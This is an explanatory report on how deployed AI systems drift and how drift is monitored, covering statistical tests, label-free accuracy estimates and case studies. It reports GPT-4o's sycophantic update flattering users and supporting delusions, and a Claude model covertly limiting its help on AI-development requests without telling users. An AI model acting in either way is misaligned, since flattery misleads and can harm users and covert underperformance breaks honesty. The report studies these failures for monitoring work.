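Retraining made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and please its users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

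OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. To train such updates, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

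The evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it measured user approval, which a sycophantic model has learned to seek.

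OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, much faster than Anthropic later did in either of its episodes. The effect was strong and every user received the same update, so the reports were consistent. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

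### A supplier changes something out of view

A change that a supplier has reviewed and approved can reach its customers unannounced. A firm that bought access to Sonnet 4 from Anthropic in August 2025 had no change request to examine when the routing error began. A supplier can also make a model less capable on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it announced that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics. But the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, revealed a further restriction on requests related to advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) describes it as a silent downgrade to a less capable model, and Willison (2026) notes that Claude would limit its effectiveness on such requests without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible, a reversal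 that *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also reports. The restriction came with the model's release, so it was not itself drift. But a supplier could introduce a similar one at any time without changing the customer's configuration, and the customer would have to test the model's answers to notice it.

### The system accumulates state in use

Some AI systems store information as people use them and draw on it later. Suppose the email-sorting system saves every correction that staff make and shows the model the most recent ones as examples. If one cautious employee marks nearly everything urgent, the system will gradually do the same, even though it is working as designed and every write to the store is permitted. An integrity check doesn't help much, because the store is meant to change all day and has no fixed approved version to check against.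 OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases it broadly. In long tasks, an agent's own earlier work can similarly influence what it does next.

### Is this only poor testing?

A critic could object that the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI show poor testing, and that change control itself is sound. NIST's catalogue includes testing in change control, so on this view a company whose tests leave out the quality that matters has done change control badly. Anthropic's remedies support the objection. The company now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has built tools that make those changes easier to review and audit.

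Change records also helped with the repairs. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o because it had kept a copy. Anthropic could date each of its product changes to the day and reverse them one by one. Without those records, engineers would have had to search for a cause among everything that might have altered Claude's answers over several months.

The critic is right about much of this. Better tests would probably have caught the sycophancy, and a broader evaluation did catch the effect of the prompt line once Anthropic ran it. But tests before release cannot cover every situation. Twenty on/off settings have more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and the idle-session bug depended on a particular combination of circumstances. The load-balancing change was routine, and it did so much harm because of a routing error already more than three weeks old. A reviewer who considered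 that change alone would have had little reason to object.

A change record is also of limited use until somebody knows that the answers have got worse. On 29 August 2025, Anthropic made a change and complaints jumped the same day, but it did not immediately connect the two. In all three episodes, users' reactions helped reveal the problem, and engineers could then search recent changes for the cause. A company that continuously measured its systems' answers might have started that search sooner. Anthropic now plans to do some of this by releasing riskier changes gradually and watching them for a time before extending them to everyone.

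So the second route is an argument for better change control as well as for monitoring after release. The objection does not apply to the other three routes. A hospital cannot test a change before release if only its patients have changed. A customer cannot test a supplier's update beforehand if it doesn't know the update is coming. And a test at release cannot cover what a system will have stored six months later.

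The table shows what each kind of control can reveal, assuming the tools work and staff keep their records up to date.

| Route | Change control | Integrity monitoring | Access control | Measuring inputs | Measuring answers and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world changes | No entry for the AI system, though another team may have recorded a change to the data it uses | Match | Nothing unusual | Often a visible shift, but none if only the right answers have changed | Worse results once labels arrive; the same answers as before to a fixed set of test questions |
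| An approved change has an unforeseen effect | Full entry, marked as approved | Match with the updated baseline | Permitted edit | Usually nothing | Different answers, if the measurements include the affected cases |
| A supplier changes something | No entry in the customer's records unless the supplier gives notice | Match for the customer's own files; no check of the supplier's | Nothing unusual in the customer's logs | Usually nothing | Different answers to the same questions |
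| The system accumulates state | Usually no entry for each stored item | Match for the fixed files; no approved version of the store | Permitted writes | A change in the stored text given to the model, if anyone measures it | Different answers to the same questions, if the test uses the stored material |

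## How is a change in the inputs detected?

Inputs are the easiest to monitor because they arrive with every request and need no labels. Engineers compare a recent sample of inputs with a reference sample, such as the emails they used to test the system.

Two samples will differ a little even if nothing has changed. A two-sample test therefore assumes that both came from the same distribution, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. That probability is the p-value, and a value below 5% is commonly treated as a sign of a shift. With millions of cases, even a trivial difference will produce a low p-value, so a low p-value doesn't mean that the shift is large.

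### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The method sorts cases into groups, or bins, and compares the share in each. If pᵢ is the share of the reference sample in bin i and qᵢ is the share of the recent sample, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the firm in the email example sorts its incoming emails by length:

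| Length | Reference share | Recent share | Difference | ln(recent / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.063. By convention, firms take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat anything above 0.25 as a material change. The firm would therefore do nothing, even though the share of long emails has risen by half.

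*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both cut-offs to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who also named the index. It calls the numbers arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to any defined size of shift or allow for sampling error.

The PSI that chance alone can produce depends on the sample sizes. For an unchanged population, the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use this result to replace the usual cut-offs with statistical ones. With three bins and 100 cases in each sample, chance pushes the PSI above 0.12 about 5% of the time. With 1,000 cases in each, that threshold falls to 0.012. The firm's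 0.063 could easily be chance if each sample had 100 cases, but with 1,000 cases in each, chance would produce a value that high less than once in a million comparisons.

More bins also raise the PSI. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, an unchanged population has an average PSI of about 0.18 and a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.34, which is well above the level that is supposed to indicate a material change. Potgieter and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that treated the reference shares as known exactly. With 50 cases and ten bins, the PSI of an unchanged population reached 0.25 in 24% of runs.

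They also object that when a shift has a true PSI of 0.1, the PSI measured from 500 cases almost never reaches 0.25. This objection is weaker, since a good estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. The more serious problem is that the 0.25 threshold isn't based on the damage that shifts of that size do. They propose deciding beforehand how much movement is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether the shift exceeds it.

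PSI doesn't detect changes within a bin. If the "medium" bin covers emails of 50 to 200 words, customers could go from writing 60 words to writing 190 without changing the PSI. Narrower bins would show this change but could leave some bins nearly empty, and PSI is undefined if a bin has no recent cases. For credit risk, Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest 10 to 20 bins with at least five expected cases in each, and advise repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins. They also describe the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each sample's shares with the average of the two samples' shares, so it still works when one sample has an empty bin.

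### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares numerical values without bins. For every value z, it takes the share of each sample that is at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

Suppose 60% of the reference emails and 50% of the recent ones have at most 100 words, and the gap is no wider at any other length. Then D is 0.10. For large samples, the 5% cut-off is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which is 0.19 for two samples of 100 emails and 0.06 for two samples of 1,000.

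Most systems have many input features, and testing each one separately produces more false alarms. If a firm tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of features, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.25% to raise an alarm.

Testing features one at a time misses changes in how they are correlated. Suppose half of all emails are long, and half come from businesses and the rest from private customers. At first businesses write all the long emails, and later private customers do. Neither share has changed, so neither test will raise an alarm.

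Differences in some features can also obscure the change a test is meant to detect. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) planted changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Their KS test raised an alarm on every batch, changed or not. Two columns of identifiers differed between the reference and recent batches by about 0.20, while the planted change produced a gap of about 0.06. The team had taken the first rows of each batch instead of a random sample, and had not yet established whether the identifiers or the sampling caused the problem. Removing such columns or drawing both samples the same way would be a sensible precaution.

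### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It starts with a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cases score 1 and distant ones score nearly 0. The squared discrepancy is

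MMD² = average k within the reference sample + average k within the recent sample − 2 × average k across the two samples

If the average similarity is 0.6 for pairs within each sample and 0.5 for pairs across the two samples, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both samples came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

To get a p-value, engineers pool the cases, shuffle them into two new groups of the original sizes and recalculate MMD². They do this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD² at least as large as the one for the original groups.

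MMD would detect the exchange between businesses and private customers, because an email's length and sender both enter the similarity score. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Two samples of 1,000 cases each contain about two million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. Even on subsamples of 3,000 rows, Pullu and colleagues needed 36 seconds for each comparison.

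Their exact version also raised alarms on 98% of the batches without a planted change. They suspect this happened because they re-estimated the kernel width σ for each batch. An approximation that replaces the pairwise comparisons with averages of 200 random features worked much better and took under three seconds for batches of about 2.75 million rows. Another test counts how often a reference case's nearest neighbours also come from the reference sample. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) found in *ASK-NN* that a test of this kind could handle larger samples than MMD before running out of memory.

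### A classifier that separates old data from new

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. They label every reference case "old" and every recent case "new", train the classifier on half of each sample and test it on the rest. If the samples are the same size, a classifier that finds no difference will be right about half the time.

Suppose the classifier is right on 54% of 1,000 held-out cases. Guessing would do at least that well less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence of a shift. On 100 cases, guessing would reach 54% about a quarter of the time. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* gets its p-value by shuffling the labels instead, as in the MMD test.

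Staff can read the cases that the classifier most confidently marks as new to find out what has changed. But a classifier needs enough data to learn the difference between old and new cases, and it may learn a trivial one. If every recent email has the new year in its footer, the classifier could tell new emails from old ones almost perfectly, even though customers are writing about the same things as before.

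### *Failing Loudly* and later benchmarks

In *Failing Loudly* (2018, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran an influential early comparison of these methods. They used two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects and animals. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, removing examples of one category, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, depending on the run.

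Images have too many pixels for some tests to work well, so the team first compressed them in several ways. One was to run each image through a classifier trained to recognise the ten categories and keep only its ten output probabilities. Another used an autoencoder, a neural network that turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers. The table lists some of the methods and the share of shifts each one detected.

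| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on autoencoder output | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier separating old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because a firm that runs a classifier already has those probabilities. The team was surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the Bonferroni correction.

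Small shifts were much harder to detect. With 100 images, the best KS method caught 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. It caught slight noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. The tests also flagged a shift between the digit collection's official training and test images, whose handwritten sixes differ slightly in slant and shape. This difference did not harm the classifier's performance.

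Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2026 and got detection rates within three to five percentage points of the originals on average. The original rates therefore seem reliable for these images, but tests using artificial noise in tiny images are limited evidence of how well detection would work on a business's data.

In an experiment on the Trendyol data, Pullu and colleagues created an artificial label for each row and changed the rule that linked it to the other columns. When the change flipped 5% to 10% of all labels, the approximate version of MMD flagged 80% of the affected batches and 3% of the others. When it flipped about 0.5% or less, the method flagged none of the affected batches. An ordinary swing in the data, which the team attributes to daily traffic patterns, had raised the alarm threshold too high for such a small change to reach.

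Benchmarks add artificial changes to their data because nobody usually knows when real changes happened. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* does this in seven real data streams, for example by swapping category labels or scrambling features, both suddenly and gradually. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same test from different software libraries, since coding details may affect both accuracy and speed. It uses windows of only 16, 32 or 64 images. At such sizes, the best method in *Failing Loudly* missed more than half of the shifts, though it was tested on different images.

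### Text, images and embeddings

Two customers can ask for a refund in completely different words, so text monitors often use an embedding model. This model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers can then apply MMD or a classifier to the embeddings. For images, they can use the numbers that an image model computes just before its final classification step.

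In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a measure that groups embeddings into clusters and compares how each sample is spread across them. A score near 1 means the samples are very similar, and a score near 0 means they are very different.

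Random splits of the data, the baseline for no change, scored 0.96 on average. Samples from different periods averaged 0.54, and samples from different places 0.05. BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, separated shifted samples from random splits less clearly. The scores don't show what changed, so the researchers also read 30 representative pairs of prompts for each kind of shift. Later prompts tended to be longer and include more explicit formatting instructions.

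A change to the embedding model can look like a shift in the inputs. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that safety classifiers built on embeddings typically rely on those embeddings staying stable when the underlying model changes. A drift monitor does too. If a supplier updates the embedding model, new emails will get different numbers from old ones even if customers write exactly as before. The monitoring team should keep using one version of the model, or recalculate the reference embeddings whenever it switches.

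Sorting inputs into categories makes the results easier to interpret. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which a language model classifies each request by features such as purpose, formality and expected output length. The system uses 21 features in all, including simple measurements such as word count. Only the categories leave the protected environment, so developers never read the requests. The system compares the share of requests in each category and calculates a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the shares are identical and 0 means they match no better than randomly reshuffled ones.

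Microsoft's hand-made set of test requests for creating Excel files scored 0.284 for how closely it matched a week of real traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set built to match that traffic scored 0.917. An AI judge rated the Excel agent's accuracy at an average of 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the hand-made set had apparently overstated the agent's accuracy.

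### How Clio groups conversations

A fixed list of categories can't reveal a use that nobody thought to put on it. Anthropic built Clio to find such uses in conversations with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into numbers, and a standard clustering method groups similar ones.
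3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check by a language model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can explore on a map.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

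These safeguards have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from Clio's summaries. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

Clio can help analysts notice new kinds of use. Anthropic ran it after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and on political conversations in the months before that year's US elections. Analysts can also colour the map by how fast each group is growing. But Clio does not test whether chance could explain the growth, and several of its groups may describe the same activity. To measure a change between two months, an analyst would have to sort both months' conversations into the same groups and compare each group's share, for example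 with PSI.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It also cannot establish what users intend or what they do after a conversation ends.

### Shifts that input monitoring misses

A change in a small group can be hard to see in the overall figures. Suppose 2% of the firm's emails come from one country, where customers switch from always writing short emails to always writing long ones. The overall share of long emails rises from 30% to 32%. With two bins, the PSI is about 0.002, and the firm would need about 4,100 emails in each sample for that result to reach the 5% cut-off. Staff looking at that country alone would notice within a dozen emails. Testing every country separately would catch such changes but produce more false alarms. For shifts that affect only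 a tenth of cases, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for unusual individual inputs instead of comparing whole samples.

Compressing the inputs can remove the information that would reveal a change. In *Failing Loudly*, tests on the classifier's full probabilities detected 70% of shifts with 1,000 images, but a test on its chosen categories alone detected 46%. Sorting text into categories also loses information. Levit and colleagues had a model write requests from category descriptions and then classified the results. Requests written for rarer emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, tended to be classified as "neutral", so a monitor using these categories could miss an increase in uncertain users.

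Concept shift may not change the inputs at all, as when the firm's contract redefined "urgent". Pullu and colleagues ran PSI and similar one-feature tests on artificial data in which the right answers changed but the inputs did not. The tests detected nothing in four of the five families of data, and detected the change in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the software generated it. MMD detected the changes in all five, but the researchers had included the right answers in the data they tested.

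They suggest that a firm without the right answers could include the model's predictions instead. That may help detect other shifts, but not a pure concept shift, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

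## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one?

A large change in the inputs may do no harm, and a system can get much worse even if its inputs stay the same. If customers start writing longer emails and the model sorts long ones as well as short ones, its accuracy doesn't fall. But the contract's new definition of "urgent" made the model miss many more urgent emails.

It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. The monitor detected no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, a change in how many BNP blood tests doctors ordered for heart failure did produce a shift. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, the model's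 AUROC fell by 0.26. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The direct way to measure harm is to compare the system's answers with the correct ones, called labels, but labels can be expensive, late or permanently missing. A hospital has to pay an expert to read an X-ray. It may have to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient is readmitted within that time. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

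### Labelling a random sample

If labels are merely expensive, a firm can buy a few. Suppose staff check 400 random emails from last month and find that the model sorted 344 correctly, or 86%. With p for this share and n for the number of emails, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.86 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14/400) = 0.86 ± 0.034

Accuracy is therefore probably between 82.6% and 89.4%. That whole range is below the busy month's 90%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Narrowing the range to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 4,600 labels.

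A real fall may still be too small to matter. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that teams should test separately for a shift in the data and for a loss of performance larger than a margin set in advance. If the firm can tolerate a loss of five points, it is testing whether accuracy has fallen below 85%, and this sample gives no good evidence that it has. Their position paper reports no experiments. It cites a review that found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

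The formula assumes that the labels are correct and that the sample is a random draw from current cases. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, warn about hospitals that keep the make-up of their sample constant. If a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, a monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women gives an accuracy of 89%. If the patients change from mostly men to 90% women, true accuracy drops to 81%, but a sample with the same make-up still gives 89%.

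Rare categories are another difficulty. In a quiet month, only about 20 of the 400 emails would be urgent, and the model would miss about two of them. Dolin and colleagues advise against using this formula when fewer than five errors are expected. The firm could label extra emails from the flagged pile, where urgent ones are more common, if it then weights each email to correct for the uneven selection.

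### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting reuses labels from the reference data. Say 80% of the reference emails were short and 20% long, and the model was right on 95% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones, or 90% overall. This month half the emails are long. Each reference email gets the weight

w(x) = P_recent(x) / P_reference(x)

which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a short email and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a long one. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, and nobody has labelled a single new email.

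Reweighting the reference data works under covariate shift, where the right answer for any given input stays the same. The reference data must also contain every kind of input that now arrives. If customers start writing in Portuguese and the reference data has no Portuguese emails, there are no relevant examples to reweight.

Faulty data can break the first condition. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and considers cases where the population and the data quality change together. In a hospital, a blank laboratory result may have meant that a doctor saw no need for the test, but after a data feed fails, it may belong to a very sick patient. Weighting would treat the new blanks like the old ones and overestimate how many of these patients are healthy.

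Under label shift, the weights depend on the true category instead. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate the new category shares without new labels. If s is the share of urgent emails, the email model flags 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) of all emails. In the quiet month it flagged 14%, so s = (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5%, which is the correct share.

### Using the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability, or confidence, with each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 88% of the answers it gives with 88% confidence. Its average confidence is therefore an estimate of its accuracy.

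The same idea gives estimates of particular kinds of error. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the method used in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. If a model flags three emails with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, the expected number of correct flags is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, and the expected number of false alarms is 0.7.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that this is often worse when some categories are much rarer than others, and they correct the confidence for each category separately. But a correction fitted to old data may not suit new data.

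Average thresholded confidence (ATC) needs less from the probabilities. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced it, and later studies use it as a standard for comparison. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference data, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of the reference cases exceed, say 0.72.
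3. Count the share of new cases above 0.72. If it is 84%, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

The probabilities no longer have to be accurate, but the share of cases above the threshold must still match the share the model gets right.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on existing labelled datasets so they could check the estimates. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they calibrated the models on reference data. Their version of importance weighting used only the model's confidence, not the full inputs. The disagreement method trains the model twice and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which the two copies differ.

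| Test data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected again or in other styles (ImageNet) | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC did best in all four rows, but its estimate was still off by 11 points on average with new subtypes. That is a serious weakness in a monitor, since new kinds of case are one of the main things a firm would want to detect.

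### Why no method without labels always works

Suppose a calibrated model sorts 1,000 emails into two categories with an average confidence of 88%. It gets 880 right, so its average confidence correctly estimates its accuracy. Then the right answer changes for a random tenth of the emails. Of those 100, the model had 88 right, which become wrong, and 12 wrong, which become right. It now gets 880 − 88 + 12 = 804 right, an accuracy of 80.4%. The estimate is still 88%, because the emails and the model's answers and probabilities have not changed. Estimates from ATC and importance weighting would not change either.

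No formula could detect the difference in accuracy from the unlabelled data, because that data is identical before and after the change. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the model, nobody can work out its accuracy on new data unless the old labels and the new inputs together determine P(y|x), the probability that answer y is right for input x.

The choice of assumption can change the estimate greatly, even when what counts as a right answer hasn't changed. In the email example, flags fell from 260 to 140 per 1,000 emails. If this is label shift, 32% of the flags are right. If the firm instead assumed covariate shift, and that a flagged email is as likely to be urgent as it was in the busy month, it would conclude that 69% of its flags are right and that overall accuracy has risen to about 93%. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so the firm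 would need labels to tell which assumption is right. If it labelled 50 flagged emails, it would expect about 16 correct flags under the first assumption and about 35 under the second.

Newer methods still need an assumption, but a different one. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) covers shifts in which only some features change their relationship to the rest of the data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, general-purpose model, because estimates based only on a model's own outputs amplify its biases under shift. A second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but not when the definition of "urgent" has changed and nobody has given either model the new one.

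### An alarm that tries to ignore harmless shifts

Some monitors try to detect a fall in accuracy without estimating accuracy itself. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called D3M. It generates many slightly different versions of a model, all consistent with the training data, and records how far the answers of the most divergent version are from the model's usual answers. It first does this repeatedly on reference data to learn the normal range, then raises an alarm if the difference on new data is unusually large. The idea is that the versions will give different answers where the model learned little from the training data, and that the model is more likely to be wrong there.

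The team tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. For tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, D3M detected 89% of the shifts from 10 slides and 99% from 50, while a version of the MMD test detected 42% and 69%. For heart-disease records, D3M detected 69% from 50 cases, though its results varied widely between runs. A classifier that separated old data from new detected 98%.

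D3M was also tested on a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 and followed in half-year steps. The data shifted but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the methods it was compared with. This result is encouraging, but D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and it too would miss a pure concept shift.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

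Even labels that arrive on time can mislead, because people act on predictions. Suppose a model flags 200 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Half of them would return without a follow-up appointment, and an appointment prevents 40% of those returns. If doctors follow up nobody, 100 of the flagged patients return and 50% of the flags look right. If they follow up half the patients, 80 return and the figure is 40%. If they follow up everyone, it is 30%. The model appears to get worse as doctors come to trust it and follow up more patients, even though it hasn't changed.

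Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) analyse this readmission problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. They point out that the opposite bias also occurs. "Low-risk" predictions look more reliable than they are when a hospital checks them only among untreated patients, who tend to be the healthiest. In an earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used simulations to investigate how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

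Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) note in *Actions Have Consequences* that a lender that charges risky borrowers more may push some of them into default. They propose testing whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning predictions to cases at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the true outcome rates are 50% and 30%, their formula gives a minimum of about 46 cases per group. If the rates are 32% and 30%, the minimum is about 4,100. With these minimum group sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time.

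Random assignment is often unethical, since it could mean withholding care from patients who need it. Evaluators can instead use ordinary records and adjust for each patient's chance of treatment, but only if the hospital recorded what influenced the doctors' decisions. Missing labels need a similar adjustment. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both covariate shift and the past decisions that determined which outcomes were observed. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected for only one.

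Retraining can make the problem worse. If follow-up keeps high-risk patients out of hospital, a new model trained on the results may learn to rate such patients as low-risk. Monitors should therefore record who received treatment alongside each prediction and outcome.

### The dispute over input alarms

Some practitioners regard input alarms as mostly noise and would monitor outcomes instead. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) partly supports this view. In its simulations of 30 days of monitoring, the population stability index was again unreliable on small samples, in this case batches of fewer than about 200 cases. According to the paper, engineers who get too many alerts also begin to ignore them or switch them off.

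Even correct alarms can do harm if a system responds to each one automatically. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn from a continuous stream of data. Having more correct alarms was associated with higher error in 12 of 29 set-ups and lower error in two. The other 15 showed no significant link. These results are correlations, and they depended on how the researchers decided which alarms were correct.

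The opposing argument is that outcomes often come too late. Kore and colleagues used a model that looks for 14 findings to examine 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's average AUROC barely changed, but a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay. They conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance.

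The model's stable average performance is not enough to show that the same result was a false alarm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the average does not show that the model was useful for patients who had it. The labels also came from software that read radiologists' reports, and the shift could have affected that software.

However, the study suggests that a warning may come late. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected an excess of men only once the researchers had filled 40% of the recent sample with extra male patients. With 500 images, it never detected the excess, and a small hospital might need months to collect 4,000. The test was also more sensitive to some groups than others. It detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 when they filled 5% of the sample, but detected extra patients over 65 only when they filled 30%.

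Subasri and colleagues found that retraining their model when the inputs shifted worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals. They also report that, during the pandemic, retraining in this way raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with not retraining. That figure is hard to accept because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The declines they report elsewhere are also mostly much smaller.

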